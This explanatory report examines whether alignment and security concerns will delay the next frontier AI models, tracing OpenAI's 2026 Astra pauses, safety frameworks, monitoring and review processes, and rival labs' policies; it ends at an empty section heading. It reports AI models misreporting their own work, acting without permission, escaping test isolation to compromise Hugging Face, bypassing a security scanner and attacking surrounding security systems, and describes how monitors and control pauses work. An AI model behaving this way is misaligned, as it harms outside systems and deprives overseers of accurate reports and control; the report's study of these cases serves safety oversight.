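# Will alignment and security delays hold back the next one or two generations of frontier AI models?

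## What counts as a delayed release, and what is a model generation?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2026 both companies held models back over safety and later released stronger ones. Neither was stopping altogether in August, when Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), described both as giving some models to select partners first and slowing the release of others, and OpenAI as also pausing some of its work.

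Delays like these raise three questions, from narrowest to broadest. The first is whether a model misses its developer's planned release date. The second is whether a company falls behind its rivals. A developer can postpone a model and still be ahead of its nearest rival, or lose its lead without postponing anything. The third is whether the public frontier, the best AI that anyone can use or buy at a given moment, improves more slowly. If a rival already sells a stronger model than the one OpenAI is holding back, OpenAI's delay does not slow the public frontier.

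### The path from training to release

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), setting the model tasks and rewarding it for results, which makes it better at long jobs such as building software. They test the model for ability and danger both during and after training. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model for its own work, often before any release. A restricted release gives the model only to selected organisations, and a general release opens it to the public or to any paying customer.

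A safety concern can stop a model at any of these stages. During pretraining, safety work mostly means choosing data, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists filtering pretraining data as one of five current safeguards. A developer could also halt development altogether, although a model that only predicts text has no tools to do harm with. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes commitments to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the right protections are in place.

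RL carries more risk because the model acts. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI's reasons for strict controls on research in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Models at this stage have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them in far larger teams than the public would, in one case 10,000 agents on a single math problem. Training also involves a huge number of actions that no person reviews individually. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation.

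Bad test results can halt work on a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published rules linking dangerous abilities to required safeguards, a Critical rating calls for safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. Testing can also stop because the test is unsafe to run, as OpenAI discovered in July. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute sees risks emerging earlier than they used to, during development.

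Internal deployment takes the model out of its sealed research environment. At OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞, a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its infrastructure. The company therefore runs what its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. A model that fails does not reach the staff, and one that passes may still be withdrawn later. OpenAI has described pausing the internal deployment of a model that worked around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own.

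OpenAI runs additional alignment and safety tests before general release, and uses outside testers for its most capable models. After release, it can still intervene in particular uses. Astra runs under monitors that stop a task if the model appears to be doing something unauthorised.

### Alignment readiness and security readiness

When a developer says that a model isn't ready, it may mean one of two things. The first is that the model lacks alignment readiness, which is enough evidence that it does what its developer and users intend, including when it acts on its own. GPT-6.1 Astra lacked this evidence. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.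 It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

Security readiness means having enough protection against misuse or theft of the model, and against harm it could do to outside systems during training or testing.

Misuse is the familiar case, in which a customer tries to talk the model into writing a cyberattack. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is one reason OpenAI also runs separate detectors and watches for suspicious accounts.

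Theft matters because a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. OpenAI's August measures for Astra included stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. By the September launch, the company was also encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training.

A model can harm outside systems without being released to customers or stolen. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

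That incident was a failure of both alignment and security, which often occur together but need different fixes. After July, OpenAI rebuilt much of the isolation, network controls and monitoring around its models, strengthened alignment training, and continued work on Astra. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the problem was the model's own behavior, and the company chose to put its effort into later models. These are only two cases at one company, but they suggest that it is easier to fix a security gap around an existing model than an alignment gap within it.

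### Five outcomes with one name

News reports use "delay" for a training pause, a later release date, a restricted release, a release with some abilities blocked, and a cancellation. OpenAI's Astra models went through all five between July and September 2026.

A training pause interrupts a model's development, but the model it delays may not be the one in the news. OpenAI's two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, but the large RL runs that OpenAI held back for longer were for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August, six days before it released the first version.

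In the plainest sense, a delayed release is one that comes later than planned, but this kind of delay is often the hardest to measure. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks. It gave no original date, so outsiders cannot say how many days the release was delayed.

A restricted release can last for days or have no stated end. On 3 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to "a limited set of organizations", with paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days" (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). Semafor reported that the early access was to let businesses fix their own weaknesses first (*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models much more tightly. It initially judged Mythos too dangerous for the public, and when Mythos 5 arrived in June, only organisations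 that already had Mythos Preview could use it (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026).

On the same day, though, Anthropic put nearly the same model on general sale. Claude Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and it passes sensitive questions about cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers at first. Such a model has been released as far as most buyers are concerned, but its blocked abilities are still unavailable to security researchers without special access. Other buyers may be affected too, since OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security.

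A cancelled model never comes out. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but OpenAI dropped it in late September. Even a cancellation may set customers back only temporarily, since a stronger successor can replace the dropped model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after the Journal's report.

Of the five, only a training pause necessarily slows a model's development. The others can leave the model's abilities unchanged and affect only who may use it, when, and for what. The developer's own staff may keep working with the model in the meantime, so a delay for customers need not slow the developer's research by the same amount.

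### Two readings of "the next two generations"

Strictly, a model generation is a major new model family. GPT-6 began a new generation after GPT-5, while GPT-6.2 is a point release within the GPT-6 generation. OpenAI's language fits this definition. It headed its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* "A new generation of intelligence", and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

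"Next generation" is also used loosely to mean whichever model comes next. Zeff called GPT-6.1 Astra OpenAI's "next-generation AI model", though its version number marked it as a point release. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) described it in nearly the same words.

The looser use has some merit, because developers choose their own version numbers and a small change in the number can accompany a large gain in ability. On a set of hacking exercises reported by SC Media, GPT-5 succeeded 27% of the time in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a point release, succeeded 76% of the time that November. Other point releases bring smaller gains. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, cites OpenAI's figure of a 5.2-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

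The two readings give very different calendars.

| Step | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major generation, OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | about 13 months |
| Major generation, Anthropic | Claude 4, May 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | about 12½ months |
| Point release, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 75 days |
| Point release, Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, on sale by 3 September 2026 | under 3 months |

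If "the next two generations" means point releases, and these keep coming every two to three months, OpenAI's next release after GPT-6.2 Astra would come between mid-January and mid-February 2027, and the one after that between mid-March and mid-May. The question would then be settled little more than five months from December 2026.

If "generation" means a major generation, Anthropic's next is due around the end of June 2027 and OpenAI's around October 2027, seven to ten months from now. The following ones would come in about July 2028 and autumn 2028, nearly two years from now.

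These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume a regular pace based on only one interval per company, which is weak evidence, and even the past dates depend on what counts as an arrival. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) gives 9 June for Fable 5, but selected organisations had Mythos Preview in April. Counting from April shortens Anthropic's gap to about eleven months.

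The gaps between releases already include delays. GPT-6 Astra would have come out sooner without the summer's safety work, and the step from GPT-6 would have taken four to eight weeks instead of 75 days if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned. A future model could therefore match the gaps in the table and still be delayed.

The relative size of a delay depends on what counts as a model generation. OpenAI's two-week RL pause equals almost a fifth of the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but less than 4% of the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

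## What must a model pass before its developer will release it?

Frontier developers use safety frameworks, which are rules they write for themselves, to decide whether to release a model. METR compared the published frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that most work similarly. The company describes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk. It tests its models against them and adds stronger protections when a model crosses one.

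The frameworks differ in how strong those protections must be, who judges them, and whether the company may go ahead without them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most useful to follow step by step because OpenAI invoked it when it paused work on Astra in August 2026.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025 and was still using it when it rated Astra Critical for hacking in September 2026. The framework covers only harms that kill or badly hurt thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. Simplified versions of these thresholds follow.

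| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with connected equipment and no human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
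| AI research | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI cannot deploy a model rated High until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also protect the model against theft during development. If the model is rated High for hacking, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before using it internally on a large scale.

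A Critical rating applies earlier, during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so as a stopgap it required itself to halt further development until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra did so before the update. In mid-August OpenAI was still promising a revision. Two weeks later it rated Astra under the 2025 text and described the safeguards it now considered necessary. The length of a Critical halt therefore depends on how fast OpenAI can write its own standard and then meet it.

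### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could do with the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

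The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence from expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside testers. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did the same with Astra in August.

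For a model over the threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI must base its case on at least one of several claims. On misuse, it can argue that users won't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. On harm by the model itself, it can argue that the model can't act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers will stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need.

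Any one of these claims can be enough, so OpenAI may release a model with imperfect alignment if it trusts its monitoring. It may also count limiting access to a small, vetted group of customers as a safeguard, which makes a restricted release a natural first step for a model whose other protections are unfinished.

Many releases need much less of this work. The framework applies when a new or updated model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers. OpenAI expects to reuse most of its protections from one release to the next. A point release with familiar abilities should therefore get through faster than the first model to reach a new level, all else being equal.

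### Who can say no at OpenAI

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, more testing or different safeguards, and should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. Company leaders also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. They can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework.

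The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the executives. The committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them, so on paper people outside management can stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes safety and security decisions as the one narrow area where OpenAI's nonprofit kept total control, under commitments that state attorneys general obtained.

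It is less clear how well the lower levels work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned top executives by email months before the Hugging Face incident. The executives answered that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The warnings concerned the security of OpenAI's systems, not the rating of a model, but the executives still put a release date ahead of a safety objection from staff.

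There is also a dispute about who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The gap before deployment

OpenAI's 2025 framework covered misalignment mainly as a way for a very capable model to cause a catastrophe. It listed tendencies such as deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards as "research categories", without thresholds of their own. A model rated High needed a report on misalignment safeguards. The framework set no separate threshold for misleading users about the model's work or acting without permission, the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. It mentioned lying to users as evidence against the claim that a model follows instructions, but OpenAI could still have based its case for release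 on another claim, such as that the model was well overseen. The written rules therefore did not clearly require the cancellation.

The larger gap was in training and testing. OpenAI required security controls during the development of a High model, but most of the safeguards against the model's own behavior applied only once people started using it. The July incident happened before then, during a test. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running unmonitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

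OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for RL training and for tests with tools on all models at or above the level of its Sol line.

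Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Safety rules can therefore slow development slightly but constantly, as well as stop it occasionally.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 describe what the safety documentation for a frontier RL run should contain. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behavior nobody has seen before.

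The procedure for approving a training run is stricter than the one for releases. 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The team that wants to train the model makes the case for the run, covering alignment training, isolation and live monitoring. Someone outside that team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

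An approved run can still be paused. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If staff discover a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI plans to pause every run that depends on that case. The leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and this counts in their performance review. OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, including the board committee, can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.

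These vetoes are a real change from the Preparedness Framework, under which executives can overrule or bypass their safety advisers. But the people who hold the vetoes are also executives, and some are responsible for the research they would be stopping. The guidelines were also provisional in September. OpenAI was putting them into practice but expected to revise them within weeks, and it had not finished the framework that would make them formal rules.

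In November, OpenAI set out the rest of the release process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. During research, the priority is containment. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and 日本時事新聞 reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. The emphasis shifts to alignment tests and close observation before staff use, and then to protection against misuse and misbehavior on a large scale before release.

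OpenAI can now stop a model at several points where it previously had few formal checks, which makes some delay more likely for each new model. Delays may also be harder to see, because a model that fails an early review may never have had a public release date. The effect on total time is uncertain, though, since a flaw that OpenAI finds before a long training run is probably quicker to fix than the same flaw in a finished model.

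### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it made a stricter promise than OpenAI's by committing to stop training or hold back a model if the company lacked the safeguards for that model's abilities. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses capability thresholds to determine when protections must become stronger. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reach it need better defenses against misuse and theft.

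Under the 2025 version, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, adds that high-risk cases go up to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Once a model reached a high level of ability in AI research, Anthropic would also have to make an "affirmative case" about misalignment, which OpenAI's policy did not require. It would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

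Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped its promise to stop on its own whenever safeguards fell short, and turned the most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It also set public safety goals for itself and committed to publishing a regular Risk Report on its models. A missing safeguard no longer leads automatically to a delay, so the company's leaders have more discretion over whether to release a model. A looser rule doesn't always mean a quicker release, though, as Anthropic restricted Mythos two months later.

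Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company tests for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels, so that it has time to prepare. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a test finds such signs, DeepMind draws up a response plan for approval by one or more of Google's internal bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council. The September 2025 version of the framework requires a safety case review before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level, and also before large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. OpenAI published its own guidelines on safety cases a year later. DeepMind's framework also covers models that might undermine human control, although the company describes that part as exploratory.

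### xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

Elon Musk's xAI is unusual in setting numerical limits. Under its 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than one in twenty requests for forbidden help in areas such as biological weapons. It should also lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Both limits are easy to understand, but the second is lenient, since a model could lie in nearly half of the cases and still pass.

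Meta's 2025 framework resembles OpenAI's. Meta would keep a high-risk model in-house until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a critical-risk model.

None of the 12 companies in METR's comparison is Chinese. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that include testing their models for dangers. But without published thresholds, outsiders have little way of telling when one of these firms would hold a model back.

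### When a rival goes first

Safeguards take time, and they protect the public less if a competitor already offers the same dangerous ability without them. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that ability.

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information to back this up.

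These conditions are weaker than they look. The more dangerous the rival's model is, the less risk OpenAI's would add, which makes it easier to argue that overall risk is hardly changing. It is also easy to have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none. The duty to make an announcement is probably the strongest protection, since it would let outsiders object.

A less conspicuous provision carries no such duty. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. A rival's release can therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

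OpenAI listed its approach to rivals among the key changes in the 2025 version. Anthropic has moved further in the same direction:

| Anthropic's policy | When a rival's conduct could change Anthropic's own |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent |
| October 2024 | If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world |
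| February 2026 | Anthropic commits to a delay only if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |

If Anthropic had relaxed its commitment under the 2024 version, it would have had to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Under the 2026 version, a developer in second place no longer has such a commitment, so it has nothing to relax.

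Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's danger thresholds also depend on competitors, because they concern models that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, and a model is no longer unique once a competitor sells an equivalent.

All four companies have left themselves a way to proceed if others do. These clauses matter most for a developer that is behind. The leader can't justify a release by citing a competitor's stronger model that lacks safeguards, so its rules should constrain it more. A delay by the leader is also the most likely to hold back the public frontier.

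### What outsiders can check

Some of the conditions are easy to measure, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, how long staff take to answer an alarm, or how many seconds it takes to shut a model down. But the decision to release depends on less exact criteria, and two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results meet them. OpenAI, for example, has to judge whether a target is "reasonably hardened", whether help to a novice is "meaningful", and whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

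In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that some of its tests can help rule out a new level of danger, but a worrying score doesn't prove that a model has reached it. In both cases, the company relies on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It is even less sure about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and describes its risk levels for this as exploratory, except those for AI improving itself.

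Publishing the governance framework gives outsiders a broader account of OpenAI's promises, but publication has limits. The framework covers any risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. However, when OpenAI published the newer document in May, it still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, the company can redact the results it releases, and it brings in outside testers when it decides that a model warrants them and good ones are available.

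OpenAI went further in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, inviting METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. With this access, assessors can test claims that nobody could check from a published report. However, the program is a pilot, and the Preparedness Framework still leaves the release decision to OpenAI's leaders.

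Outside assessors also depend on staff who will talk to them. Just after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the board committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They warn that their dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what contact with outside experts is allowed. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. All three deny being the source of a leak to the press. If they are right about the effect on former colleagues, staff will find it harder to be candid in the dissenting reports that OpenAI now wants before each training run.

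## When have safety concerns delayed a frontier model, and for how long?

AI developers have held models back over safety concerns since at least 2019. At first they withheld finished models from the public while they tested them or watched for misuse. In 2026 OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and eleven days in September.

### Delays before 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, recalls that the company said the model was too dangerous. OpenAI released increasingly large versions during the year, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. The model hardly changed in that time. OpenAI used the delay to monitor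 how people used the smaller versions, and found no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and went on sale on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. Not all of that time should count as delay, because the company had not promised an earlier date and turning any trained model into a product takes time.

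The clearest early case is OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor its use or take it back. On 12 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was postponing the following week's planned launch to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he didn't know how long this would take. It was the model's second postponement that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned July launch.

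### Two months without Mythos

In 2019 and 2025 OpenAI was mainly worried that other people might misuse its models. Anthropic had the same worry in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

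The public waited about two months for a Mythos-class model. This was a two-month delay only if Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos Preview to the public in April. Anthropic continued its own work in the meantime, and by June it had moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5.

Restricting access protects against misuse by customers but does less to control the model's own behavior. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

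OpenAI and Anthropic both had evidence of models overstepping their limits, but only OpenAI paused training. When OpenAI announced the pause in August, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require one, Axios reported. The institute's findings cast doubt on that claim, unless the tests were run without the guardrails Anthropic had in mind.

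### The pause after Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

OpenAI responded in stages, according to its 18 August post. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It used the two-week RL pause to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses by attacking them itself.

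OpenAI's two-week pause in training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had already suspended some internal use of a model trained for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI used those failures to build new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July.

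The August measures are hard to attribute to a single cause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. The company describes them in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) as part of a broader tightening of standards as models become more capable. Yet on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The cause matters for predicting further delays because a company can fix the weakness behind one accident, but if more capable models need stricter controls, similar delays are likely with later models.

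#### The largest training run

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. In mid-August it was still using smaller training runs to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

The hold therefore lasted more than two weeks, and less than two months if it began after the July incident. The time lost is less certain, because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, which leaves unclear whether the run was already under way when the hold began. If it was, the hold delayed it directly. If not, the hold caused a delay only if everything else was ready.

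Other work took longer to return to normal. On 18 August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so work on making the models more capable probably waited longer. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It acknowledged that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

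The 20% overhead for monitoring continues after training restarts. If monitoring adds 20% to a job's computing, ten days of work would take twelve on the same chips. A whole training run should slow by less, because some of its computing goes into updating the model. OpenAI can also add chips to offset the slowdown. It says the overhead varies substantially between kinds of training and testing.

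### Astra's late release

OpenAI was already slowing its research when its tests of Astra gave it another reason to do so. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

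OpenAI then spent part of the next three and a half weeks testing how capable the model was. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen relevant answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also defeated the protections of a hardened browser in tests led by experts. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

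Before release, according to the same post, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky, and gave its monitors more of those users' conversations to examine. If the new monitors for unauthorised actions interrupt a task, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through OpenAI's developer interface stops.

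Astra's alignment had also improved, but much of the work behind this began before the delay. OpenAI credits several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more careful grading during RL. In one simulation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's launch page gave similar figures of 48% for Sol and zero for Astra.

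OpenAI was able to finish and test Astra's safeguards in a few weeks partly because the model was already well aligned. If Astra had behaved like Sol in those tests, OpenAI would probably have needed more time or had to rely much more on its monitors.

Better preparation might have shortened the delay. In June 2025 OpenAI had set out the safeguards it was preparing for biology while its models were still approaching the High threshold. But when it discovered in early August that Astra might already be over the Critical threshold for hacking, it had not yet settled what safeguards such a model would need.

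GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the August warning. OpenAI had not announced a date for the model, so the delay is an estimate:

- The low estimate is about two weeks. This assumes that the RL pause pushed the release back by its full length, and that the work after 7 August took no longer than ordinary preparation for launch would have done.
- The high estimate is about six weeks, which adds the two-week pause to the 27 days between warning and launch. For this to be right, Astra would have to have been otherwise ready for customers on 7 August. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI was still evaluating it.

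### Eleven days in September

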